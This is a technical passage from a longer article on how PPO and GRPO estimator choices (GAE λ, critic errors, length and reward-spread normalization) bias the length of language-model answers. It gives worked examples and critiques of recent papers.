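The critic stuck at zero trains the model to stop, although the reward does not penalize filler. The critic stuck at 1/2 is correct on average, and it creates no net push toward stopping or continuing. But its estimate is too low after a right start and too high after a wrong one, so a model that can tell the two apart would learn to be brief when it is right and to add filler when it is wrong.

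With the exact critic, every push on θ is zero, because filler does not change the expected reward and, in this example, the outcome is already certain at token 2. If the filler came before the token that decides the answer, its credit would still include part of the random gain or loss from that token. A filler token ten places earlier would get credit of about ±0.30 (0.95¹⁰ × 1/2), which averages to zero.

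### Combining λ with even spreading

Even spreading favors longer answers when the reward is positive, and a critic that is too low favors shorter ones. A trainer who uses both can get either result, depending on length. With a critic stuck at zero, a reward R spread over T tokens gives token t credit of

(R/T) · (1 − λ^(T−t+1)) / (1−λ)

At λ = 0.95, the factor after R/T can never exceed 20, however many shares are still to come. For a reward of 1, token 2 gets the following credit:

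| Length of the answer | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.02 |

Under λ = 1, longer answers always get more credit. Under λ = 0.95, the credit peaks at seven tokens. Continuing gets more credit than stopping at token 2 if the answer ends within 31 tokens, and less if it runs to 32 or more. In the worked example, where filler brings the length to 10, the average push is +0.03, toward filler. Runs that limit answers to a few dozen tokens could therefore show the opposite length preference from runs with long reasoning.

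### Does negative reward make answers longer?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO with λ < 1 favors longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. Their theorem is about PPO's loss, the quantity that the optimizer tries to reduce, averaged over an answer's T tokens. Let D be the final TD error, meaning the reward r minus the critic's last prediction, and let ε be the largest change in the prediction from one token to the next. For long answers, the loss is proportional to

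−D / (T(1−λ)), with an error of at most about ε/(1−λ)

If the reward is −0.5, the critic predicts zero and λ is 0.95, the loss for an answer of T tokens is 10/T. The loss is therefore 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.001 for a 10,000-token answer. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors the longer answer because its loss is smaller.

That doesn't follow, because the optimizer treats the advantages as fixed numbers and changes only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. It cannot lower the loss by replacing one answer with another of a different length, and the gradient determines how each choice's probability changes. For example, suppose every answer in the worked example gets a reward of −0.5, the critic is stuck at zero, λ is 1, and the trainer adds up the token losses without dividing by length. The loss is 1 for an answer of two tokens and 5 for one of ten. Stopping and filler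 both get an advantage of −0.5, so the average update to θ is zero, and training does not favor short answers as the loss values would suggest.

At λ = 0.95, the gradient does support their conclusion. Stopping gets credit of −0.5 and filler gets −0.332. Because stopping's credit is more negative, the average push on θ is +0.042, toward filler. Dividing the loss by length, as they do, adds to this push.

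However, the result depends on the critic. If the critic predicts −0.5, all the advantages are zero and there is no push. If it overshoots to −0.6, the push reverses. Fatemi and colleagues rule out these cases by assuming that D has the same sign as the reward. They argue that the critic starts near zero and that a penalty on changing it keeps its predictions closer to zero than the true return. The assumption is plausible early in training but does not hold for PPO in general.

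The error term is also a problem for long answers, because the main term shrinks as the answer gets longer and the error term does not. With |D| = 0.5 and 10,000 tokens, the main term is sure to dominate only if the prediction never changes by more than 0.00005 from one token to the next.

To test the idea, Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, on four olympiad problems that it never solved, even with extensive sampling. Every answer therefore got a reward of −0.5. With λ = 0.95 and a limit of 20,000 tokens, answers grew longer as the loss fell. The researchers call this direct evidence that minimizing the loss makes answers longer.

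The correlation between length and loss is weak evidence because, under the paper's formula, the loss falls whenever answers get longer, whatever the reason. The growth in length is more telling. With a constant reward, the true gradient of expected reward is zero, so the growth must have come from the way PPO estimates the gradient, from another term in the training objective, or from chance. The experiment does not separate the effect of λ from the effect of dividing by length.

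A run with λ = 1 could have separated them, but when Fatemi and colleagues tried one, the critic's training targets grew exponentially from about step 100 while the reward stayed at −0.5. They attribute this growth to errors that accumulate at λ = 1. In the GAE formula, however, the value estimates in the summed TD errors cancel when λ = 1, so the target for every token is exactly the final reward, −0.5. The growth must therefore have had another cause in the training set-up.

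They also trained on problems that the model could sometimes solve. After PPO on eight such problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer length on four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The shorter answers fit their theory, but the reward could also explain them. On MATH-500, the model's right answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519, so reinforcing right answers would tend to shorten its answers anyway. An answer that hit the token limit before giving a boxed result would also get −1 instead of −0.5.

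In other experiments, answer length followed different trends under the same λ, so λ alone evidently does not determine whether answers grow. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) ran PPO with λ = 0.95, a reward only for correct results, and a KL penalty, which lowers the expected reward of longer answers. Answers grew longer when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, but not when they trained the same model on coding or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics.

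### Critics that start out too low

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) report the clearest case of critic error changing answer length. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with two common choices, λ = 0.95 and a critic that starts as a copy of a reward model. The model's answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward came from a rule-based checker that was unlikely to give short answers higher rewards, so they looked for the cause in the advantages.

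A reward model is trained on finished answers, so it tends to score unfinished text lower the earlier the text breaks off. When it is used as a critic, its predictions therefore start too low and rise as the answer goes on. This makes the TD errors positive and gives the earliest tokens the largest advantages. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the language model is biased toward early tokens and so produces shorter answers.

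The measurement is convincing, but the explanation leaves out a step. A bonus shared by every possible token at a given position is a baseline, so it doesn't change the average update. Answers get shorter because stopping gets a higher advantage estimate than continuing. When the model stops, the actual reward immediately replaces a prediction that was too low, and the last token gets credit for the whole increase, whereas continuing produces more text that the critic also undervalues. By the formula above, if the critic is 0.5 too low throughout, stopping has an advantage of nearly 0.5 over writing another 100 tokens.

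The proposed remedy, VC-PPO, has two parts. Value pretraining trains the critic on answers from a frozen copy of the model before the model starts to learn. Decoupled GAE uses λ = 1 for the critic's training targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. If λ were 0.95 for both, the final reward would have a weight of only 0.006 in the critic's target 100 tokens earlier, and the critic would learn mostly from its own predictions. After value pretraining, answer length no longer collapsed.

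With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME problems, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1:

| λ for the policy | AIME score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The paper offers a proof that any critic can be used at any λ without adding bias, which contradicts Schulman and colleagues. The proof correctly removes the baseline V(h_t), but the critic's later predictions remain in the estimate and can bias it. The good results at λ = 0.95 and 0.99 therefore show only that the bias did less harm in this set-up than the noise at λ = 1, not that it was zero.

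DeepSeek, by contrast, found that PPO did consistently better with λ = 1 than with 0.95, according to *Hista and Numca* (2026). Using separate λ values for the policy and the critic may explain the difference, because in ordinary PPO a lower λ also degrades the critic's training targets.

### Adapting λ to the length of the answer

With a fixed λ, the final reward counts for less at the start of a long answer than at the start of a short one. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, let λ rise with the answer's length l:

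λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

VAPO sets α to 0.05, which gives λ = 0.95 for a 400-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. It adds this and several other changes to VC-PPO. Qwen2.5-32B was trained with all the changes, then with each one left out in turn. The scores are on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Version | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 60 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
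| Without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

With ordinary PPO, the model again stopped reasoning and gave short, direct answers. Starting with an accurate critic therefore mattered more than the choice of λ.

Under this formula, the weight of the final TD error at the first token of a long answer is about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. At α = 0.05 this is about two billionths, so the early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that α = 0.4, which gives a weight of 8%, worked best. In that study, models trained with a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but their performance on validation problems then declined. Setting λ = 1 avoided this decline but slowed learning. *Le Critique* (2026) used λ = 0.999888, which lies between the two values DeepSeek compared, so that the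 first token of an 8,192-token answer would keep 40% of the final signal. In runs with two random seeds, this clearly beat λ = 1.

Length-adaptive λ can bias the update even with an exact critic, because λ is set from the response's final length, which depends on the tokens sampled after token t. If length and success are related, the weighted TD errors after token t may not average to zero.

### Applying λ only at segment boundaries

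Gong and colleagues keep λ but change where it applies. Their method splits an answer into segments at surprising tokens, defined as those the model gave a probability below 0.2. A later TD error loses weight only when a segment boundary lies between it and the token being credited, so a long run of predictable text doesn't reduce its weight. The worked example has no boundaries, because filler and stopping each have a probability of 1/2 and the remaining tokens have a probability of 1. Both choices therefore get the full reward, and the average push on θ is zero even with the critic stuck at zero. Filler that contains surprising tokens would still lose credit.

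Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Their method averaged 40.98 across four test sets, compared with 38.89 for length-adaptive λ, 38.76 for λ = 1 and 38.08 for GRPO. GRPO became unstable, so they scored it at an earlier point in training. To check the advantage estimates, they sampled 32 continuations each from the start and the end of randomly chosen stretches of text, and took the change in average success as the stretch's true advantage. Their method's estimates correlated with this value better than ordinary GAE's did at any λ they tried.

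Their theory supports the method less well. They prove an upper limit on the bias, and this limit falls as segments get longer. But it includes the harmless baseline term, so it is not zero even at λ = 1. The proof assumes segments of equal length, which did not speed up learning in their preliminary experiments. It also assumes that the critic's error may be larger further from the end of an answer. *TPPO* (2026) trains a critic to model how the chance of success changes during an answer, but found that this critic's errors grew toward the end.

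### Critics that barely change within an answer

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compared trained critics' predictions with estimates from many sampled continuations and found that the chance of success can change sharply within an answer while the critic's prediction stays nearly flat. *Hista and Numca* found much the same on a benchmark for value estimates, where PPO's critic predicted roughly the average reward for the prompt.

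The usual training target helps to explain this. At λ = 1, every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. The average squared error over the answer's tokens is then

(average prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions within the answer

Within any single answer, the second term penalizes the critic for changing its prediction. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, predicting the exact values would still minimize the expected error, but a critic trained on few answers per prompt can reduce its error more easily by keeping its prediction constant throughout the answer.

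At λ = 1, a flat critic is no worse than a group average. At λ = 0.95, it behaves like the critic stuck at 1/2 in the worked example, shortening answers after a good start and lengthening them after a bad one. This would produce the pattern Fatemi and colleagues predicted, but because of the critic's errors rather than the size of the loss. Testing this would require measuring answer length separately after good and bad starts, with the same critic at different values of λ.

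Some trainers avoid the problem by setting λ to 1 and accepting the noise. *T1* (2026), which trains agents that work in a computer terminal, does this after a warm-up in which it trains both the model and the critic, then keeps only the trained critic. It monitors explained variance, the fraction of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for. When explained variance is negative, subtracting the critic's predictions makes the advantages noisier than using no critic. *EVPO* (2026) found that the sign of explained variance reliably predicted whether a critic helped or hurt training. But a critic with positive explained variance can still be biased at λ < 1, because explained variance does not measure whether the critic's errors differ between stopping and continuing.

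## Dividing the loss by answer length and the advantage by reward spread

GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length and the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both divisions affect what the model learns, even though GRPO has no critic whose errors could favor stopping or continuing.

### The two divisors in GRPO

For k answers to the same prompt, GRPO maximizes

(1/k) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t min( ρ_(i,t) · A_i , clip(ρ_(i,t), 1−ε, 1+ε) · A_i )

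where A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Here T_i is the length of answer i, and ρ_(i,t) is the probability ratio from PPO. The loss is the negative of the expression above. On the first update after the model generates the answers, every ratio is 1, so the update from answer i is its advantage times the sum of its token scores, divided by k · T_i.

Answers to the same prompt differ in length, so dividing by T_i changes their weights relative to each other. They all share one standard deviation of rewards, so dividing by it mainly changes the prompt's weight relative to other prompts.

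### Short right answers and long wrong ones

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a base model. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dividing the loss by answer length may have contributed to this growth.

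Suppose two right answers both have an advantage of 1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token a push of 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one, so the model learns the short answer faster. If both answers are wrong and have an advantage of −1, each token in the long answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the short one gets. Training therefore favors short answers among right ones and long answers among wrong ones.

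Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divide the loss by answer length, as GRPO does, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect the habit comes from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed size, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant.

An alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisors. In the code, a constant such as the maximum answer length replaces T_i. The result is the ordinary policy gradient with the group average as a baseline, which is unbiased up to a constant factor.

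To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B with each on questions from the MATH dataset, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward's rise slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five test benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. A Llama model with extra training on mathematical text showed the same difference. A model can also reach high accuracy without the divisors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of Dr. GRPO on eight GPUs, though Liu and colleagues did no matching run with GRPO.

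The experiment removed both divisors together, so it does not show how much of the difference came from the length divisor. Liu and colleagues' measurements of R1-Zero also fit the length argument poorly. On 500 MATH questions, the average right answer grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold. If the length divisor had been the main cause of the growth, wrong answers should have grown by a larger factor than right ones. The comparison is rough because training also changed which questions the model got wrong, and the averages leave out answers that hit the length limit.

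### Does the growing numerator cancel the divisor?

Fatemi and colleagues object that this account leaves out the numerator. A longer answer has more token terms, so their sum grows along with the length it is divided by.

They are right about the value of the loss. With every ratio at 1, an answer of any length contributes T · A / T = A. But the gradient is what matters, as with their argument about PPO. The decision to stop or continue at a given point is a single token, whose share of the update is A/T, and the extra tokens in a long answer don't offset that division by T.

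The objection is stronger if the model has a general tendency to stop that applies at every position, because every token in a long answer then affects that tendency. Suppose the model stops with probability q at each token, and one logit controls q. The score is 1 − q for the token that stops and −q for each token that continues, so an answer of T tokens has a total score of 1 − qT. The average total is zero because the average length is 1/q. Dividing the total by T gives 1/T − q, which is above zero on average because the average of 1/T is larger than 1 divided by the average length.

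With q = 0.01, a 10-token answer has a total score of 0.9 and a 1,000-token answer has −9, so a few long answers balance many short ones. Dividing by length reduces these totals to 0.09 and −0.009, so they no longer balance, and the average score is about +0.037. On average, answers with a positive advantage therefore push toward stopping and those with a negative advantage push toward continuing, as Liu and colleagues claim.

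Fatemi and colleagues use two theorems to reach the same conclusion about length. The first is that a negative advantage makes the token that ends an answer less likely. This is true of any policy gradient, with or without the divisor, and the theorem leaves out the continuing tokens, which a negative advantage also makes less likely. The second is that, of two right answers, the shorter one usually has its first token reinforced more strongly. This is because the formula includes the ratio of the two lengths, which comes from the divisor that Liu and colleagues identified.

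They also point out that GRPO's policy loss is zero on a problem the model never solves, which limits any such effect. In their run on unsolvable problems, only the KL penalty could change the model, and the shortest answers collapsed in length. GRPO's length divisor can therefore lengthen wrong answers only on prompts where the group also contains a better answer.

### Why the baseline no longer cancels

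Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives the average effect of the divisor in one line. Let S be the sum of an answer's token scores. For any number f that depends only on the finished answer, the average of f · S is the gradient of the average of f. Setting f to w(R − b), where w = 1/T and b is a fixed baseline, gives

E[ w(R − b)S ] = ∇E[wR] − b · ∇E[w]

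Without the length weight, w is always 1, so the gradient of E[w] is zero and the baseline drops out, as in the ordinary proof. With the weight, E[w] is the average of 1/T, which changes as the model learns to write longer or shorter answers, so the baseline affects the direction of the average update. The term ∇E[wR] pushes the model toward earning reward in few tokens, and a positive baseline adds a push toward longer answers.

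In the worked example, dividing the loss by answer length multiplies each push on θ, the logit for filler, by 1/2 if the answer stops at token 2 and by 1/10 if it continues with filler.

| Answer | Baseline 0 | Baseline 1/2 | Baseline 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right, stop | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |
| right, filler | +0.05 | +0.025 | 0 |
| wrong, stop | 0 | +0.125 | +0.25 |
| wrong, filler | 0 | −0.025 | −0.05 |
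| **Mean** | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| **Mean after a right first token** | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| **Mean after a wrong first token** | 0 | +0.05 | +0.10 |

With a baseline of 1/2, the two biases that Liu and colleagues describe cancel on a single shared logit. As with the critic stuck at 1/2, they do not cancel if the model's logits can differ after a good start and a bad one. Division also reduces the useful push on token 1 from 0.25 to 0.075.

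The pushes no longer cancel when many prompts share a baseline. Schwab studies training with one answer per prompt, where the baseline b is the average reward of the whole batch. In the worked example, a prompt with success rate p gives an average push on θ of −0.1 · (p − b). With b = 1/2, an easy prompt with a 90% success rate pushes filler down by 0.04, and a hard one with a 10% success rate pushes it up by 0.04.

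Schwab shows that for one particular baseline, b = E[wR]/E[w], the update follows the gradient of an accuracy that gives short answers more weight. A model can raise this weighted accuracy without solving any more problems. In the worked example, the weighted accuracy starts at 1/2. It would rise to 0.83 if every right answer stopped at token 2 and every wrong answer included filler, even though half the answers would still be right.

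### When dividing by length lowers the success rate

A biased update can still improve the model if its direction is roughly right, but Schwab constructs a case in which the direction is wrong. The model chooses among three complete answers, each with its own logit, and the baseline is the exact success rate of 0.9. The last column gives the average change in each logit for a learning rate of 1.

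| Answer | Probability | Length | Advantage | Advantage / length | Change in logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | 0.1 | 100 | −0.9 | −0.009 | −0.0019 |
| right, short | 0.1 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.0090 |
| right, long | 0.8 | 100 | +0.1 | +0.001 | −0.0071 |

The short right answer gets 100 times as much credit per sample as the long right answer, and its logit rises. The logits of the long right answer and the wrong answer both fall, but the drop is larger for the long right answer, which holds 80% of the probability. Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the wrong answer's probability rises by about 0.0003.

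With these probabilities, the reversal happens only when the other answers are more than about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also checked 1,176 settings of the three probabilities. None showed a reversal when the ratio of lengths was 10 or less, and 13% did when it was 100. These results cover only the settings checked, so they don't show how often reversals happen in real training.

It also requires length to vary among the right answers or among the wrong ones. When rewards are 0 or 1, the average of R · S is the true gradient, and the average of (1 − R) · S is its negative. Right answers alone therefore give the correct direction, and so do wrong answers with a negative advantage. If all right answers had one length and all wrong answers another, dividing by length would change the size of the average update but not its direction.

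Schwab simulated a small branching task to see what happens over a whole training run. The policy can finish at once, which takes one step and always earns the full reward, or take a revision or tool branch, each of which lasts 50 to 150 steps and earns varying rewards. It initially chooses the tool branch 80% of the time and finishes at once 10% of the time. Each run used 8,192 samples, and Schwab scaled each method's updates to the same initial size. The figures are averages over 32 runs.

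| Update | Reward at the start | Change after 512 samples | Reward after 8,192 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not divided by length | 0.855 | +0.021 | 0.955 |
| Divided by length | 0.855 | −0.004 | 0.971 |
| Divided by length, exact baseline for each request type | 0.855 | −0.004 | 0.971 |

Dividing the loss by length earned less reward than the unbiased update at first, but more later. A better baseline did not prevent the early shortfall. Schwab saw the same pattern after halving or doubling the learning rate. Length division probably led later because the shortest path in this task is also one of the best, so a bias toward short paths eventually helps. That bias would not have this advantage in a task where the best answers are long.

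### Other ways to weight the tokens

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the length divisor that differ in how much weight they give one token relative to another. Suppose a group contains two right answers, with 100 and 300 tokens, and two wrong ones, with 200 and 600. The table gives the weight of one token in each answer relative to a token in the longest answer, before multiplying by the advantage.

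| Method | Right, 100 | Right, 300 | Wrong, 200 | Wrong, 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all tokens in the group (DAPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced Aggregation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ΔL Normalization at its minimum-variance setting | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

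Dividing the loss by a constant removes the length bias, but Shen and colleagues note that it increases the variance of the gradient. If the variance from an answer grows in proportion to its length, a 10,000-token answer adds 100 times as much variance as a 100-token answer with the same weight.

Answer length can still change after the bias is removed. *Cliff* (2026) adds up the advantages of all the tokens in a group and shows that the total is positive only if right answers are longer on average than wrong ones. Consistent with this, in the model with a single stopping probability, the unbiased update's average push on the stopping logit is −q times the covariance between reward and length, so answers grow when longer ones tend to get higher rewards.

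*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes why this matters when a model must detect every object in a crowded image. A good output that lists about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that gives up early may be a tenth as long, so GRPO gives each token in the short output about ten times the weight. If the short output scores badly, the extra weight discourages giving up. But according to the paper, short outputs more often have positive advantages at the start of training, and dividing by length then pushes the model to report fewer objects.

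DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, **averages over all tokens**. It sums the token terms for the whole group and divides by the group's total length. Tokens in the same group then have equal weight, but a small bias remains because the total includes each answer's own length. With a baseline of 1/2 and weights rescaled to average 1, the push on θ after a right first token is −0.17 under GRPO and about −0.01 under token averaging with groups of 16. Groups with long answers also get less weight than groups with short ones, which does not happen with a constant divisor.

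Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, criticize token averaging for a different reason. If wrong answers are longer than right ones, more tokens carry a negative advantage, and these tokens dominate the loss. In the group above, they have twice the total weight of the tokens with a positive advantage. Huang, Zeng and colleagues call this sign-length coupling and regard it as a bias.

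With rewards of 0 and 1, right and wrong answers each give the correct direction for the gradient of expected reward on average, so changing the balance between them affects the update's size and noise but does not bias its direction. Huang and colleagues also observed that the loss stayed well above zero under token averaging and close to zero under the other rules. The loss is roughly the negative of the average advantage per token, so it must be above zero whenever wrong answers are longer. The observation therefore confirms the difference in length but provides little evidence about whether it does harm.

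Balanced Aggregation averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then combines the two averages according to how many answers each covers. In a large group, the right answers all have nearly the same weight, and so do the wrong ones, which preserves the correct direction. In a small group, the average depends on which answers were sampled. If only one answer is right, its tokens are divided by its own length, as in GRPO. GRPO's bias toward short right answers therefore remains on hard prompts, where a single right answer is common.

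Huang and colleagues compared the three averaging rules on two models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B) and two sets of mathematics problems, with everything else the same. Averaged over the four combinations, the accuracy on six benchmarks was:

| Averaging rule | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the last step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within each answer (GRPO) | 41.9% | 39.3% |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | 42.1% | 38.4% |
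| Balanced Aggregation | 42.2% | 40.2% |

The best accuracies are nearly equal, but Balanced Aggregation loses less accuracy by the end. It had the highest final accuracy in three of the four combinations. The results table gives no spread across repeated runs, so differences of one or two points may be partly due to chance.

Huang and colleagues suggest token averaging for models whose answers vary widely in length, and averaging within answers for models whose wrong answers are much longer than their right ones. The two models differ in this way, but their accuracies match the rule only loosely. On one problem set, averaging within answers gave the 7-billion-parameter model the higher final accuracy, although the rule predicted that token averaging would.

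**ΔL Normalization**, also called VL Norm, aims to reduce variance directly. He, Luo and colleagues found that gradient variance grows in proportion to answer length, so the method gives each answer a weight proportional to T^(−α), where T is the answer's length, and rescales the weights to keep their total constant. Setting α to 0 gives equal weights, and setting it to 1 gives the least variance. For two answers of 100 and 10,000 tokens, the variance at α = 1 is about a twenty-fifth of the variance with equal weights.

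He and colleagues describe the result as unbiased because the weights have a fixed total. That would be enough if an answer's length were unrelated to its gradient, but the model chooses the length, and the tokens that determine it are among those the update reinforces. At α = 1, the weights within a group have the same proportions as GRPO's, so each group's update points in the same direction as GRPO's, and only the groups' weights relative to one another change. He and colleagues report consistently better results than earlier methods across model sizes, length limits and tasks. At α = 1, any gain over GRPO must come from the change in the groups' relative weights. At lower values, it may also come from a weaker length bias.

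**Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization** (LUSPO) corrects a different algorithm, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO). GSPO replaces the ratio for each token with a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. The mean brings back a factor of 1/T in the gradient, where T is the answer's length. LUSPO cancels this factor by multiplying each answer's loss by its length.

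Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the length bias fairly harmless in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance. But GSPO clips entire answers, and with the usual asymmetric limits it removes more wrong answers than right ones. In the worked example, with a baseline of 1/2, deleting all the wrong answers changes the average push on θ from zero to −0.025, toward stopping.

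In their experiment, GSPO steadily shortened the answers of the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, while GRPO lengthened them under the same settings. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made answers grow under GSPO too, so the bias alone does not determine whether answers get longer or shorter. Answers grew faster with LUSPO. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was up to 2.9% higher than GSPO's for a 7-billion-weight model and up to 6.9% higher for a 30-billion-weight model.

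### Can a length weighting be both unbiased and neutral?

Each of these methods gives up either the true gradient or equal influence for long and short answers. In *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*, Fei Ding and colleagues (2026) claim that no weighting can preserve both when the reward depends only on the outcome. Schwab points out that the result depends on explicit assumptions about what the policy can realize, and that a biased update is not necessarily harmful.

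If 2-token answers in the worked example have weight w₂ and 10-token answers have weight w₁₀, with a baseline of 1/2, the average push on θ after a right first token is (w₁₀ − w₂)/8. Filler has no effect on the reward, so this push should be zero, which requires equal weights. But with equal weights, an answer with more uncertain choices contributes more scores, and more noise, to the update. Giving every answer the same influence would require the weight to fall with length, and the average push would then no longer be zero.

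A baseline that depends on token 1 would avoid the conflict here, but GRPO doesn't have one. Even an exact critic would not remove the bias when a choice affects both length and reward.

### Dividing by the standard deviation reweights prompts

The other divisor works differently. When rewards are 0 or 1, it never changes the direction of the average update for a single prompt. In a group with m right answers out of k, GRPO's advantages are √((k−m)/m) for right answers and −√(m/(k−m)) for wrong ones. Ignoring the length divisor, the average update from such groups is

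√(m(k−m)) / k · ∇p / (p(1−p))

where p is the model's success rate on the prompt. Whatever m is, the update points along ∇p, the true gradient. In the worked example, the average push on θ therefore stays at zero.

Dividing the advantage by the reward spread changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. In very large groups, the average update becomes ∇p divided by √(p(1−p)), where p is the prompt's success rate. This is the gradient of 2 · arcsin √p. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the derivative of this function with the "difficulty bias" that Liu and colleagues describe. The same improvement in success rate counts for more on a very hard or very easy prompt than on one of medium difficulty. Using one standard deviation for the whole batch would avoid this, since every prompt would then have the same divisor.

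The effect is weaker with groups of ordinary size because the rarest successes usually don't appear in them. The table gives the factor that multiplies ∇p.

| Success rate | Very large groups | Groups of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.33 | 2.85 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.05 | 3.73 |

With groups of 16, the factor cannot exceed √15, or about 3.87, so no prompt gets much more than twice the weight of a prompt at 50%.

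Prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 also don't dominate training when the divisor is used. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) calculates the total upward push on the right answers to a prompt with success rate p, which is p(1−p) without the divisor and √(p(1−p)) with it. Without the divisor, the push at a 1% success rate is 4% of the push at a 50% success rate. With the divisor, it is 20%, so hard prompts are still neglected, but less severely. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) makes the same point by measuring success rates on the scale arcsin √p, where GRPO's signal is nearly uniform except close to the two ends.

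Reweighting prompts can still affect answer length if length helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Suppose writing more changes the success rate with a gradient of −0.02 on a medium prompt (p = 50%) and +0.015 on a hard prompt (p = 10%). The true gradient is the sum, −0.005, which favors shorter answers. Dividing by the reward spread in groups of 16 changes the two contributions to −0.039 and +0.043, so the model learns to write more. This could explain part of the difference in length between GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

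When a reward model gives graded scores, dividing by their spread can also magnify trivial differences. Four answers with scores of 8.00, 8.00, 8.02 and 8.02 get advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as answers with scores of 6, 6, 9 and 9. If the reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, then on prompts where all the answers are otherwise equally good, length alone produces advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

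## Why answers grow longer in training: the reward or the estimator

Answers can grow longer during training for three reasons. The reward may favor length for its own sake, as when a reward model rates padded answers higher. Longer answers may be better, for instance because a longer calculation reaches the right result more often. Or the update rule may introduce a bias toward length that isn't in the reward, for example by spreading credit evenly across tokens, using an inaccurate critic or dividing by answer length.

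An unbiased update lengthens answers whenever longer ones tend to get higher rewards, whether because the reward model is biased toward padding or because the extra length improves the answers. Distinguishing these two causes requires a separate measure of quality. To test whether the update rule itself makes answers longer, researchers can change the estimator and keep the reward the same.

| Cause of growth | Same reward, new estimator | Same estimator, reward no longer linked to length |
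| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward favors length | Answers still grow | Growth stops, quality holds |
| Longer answers are better | Answers still grow | Growth stops, quality falls |
| Update rule adds a push | Growth changes or reverses | Growth continues |

These predictions concern direction, not speed. Training with a less noisy estimator can reach the same long answers in fewer steps, so a difference in length after a fixed number of steps doesn't prove bias.

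We can use the worked example to compare the sizes of the causes' effects. If a reward model adds a bonus of 0.1 to every answer with filler, the average push on θ, the logit for filler, is 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025. Even spreading gives a push of 0.05 with no bonus. To have the same effect, a reward model would need a filler bonus of 0.2, a fifth of the reward for a correct answer.

### Preference training: the 2023 experiments

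In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO on rewards learned from three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, with preferences inferred from upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues in which a model wrote both the preferred and the rejected reply, following different instructions for each.

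| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
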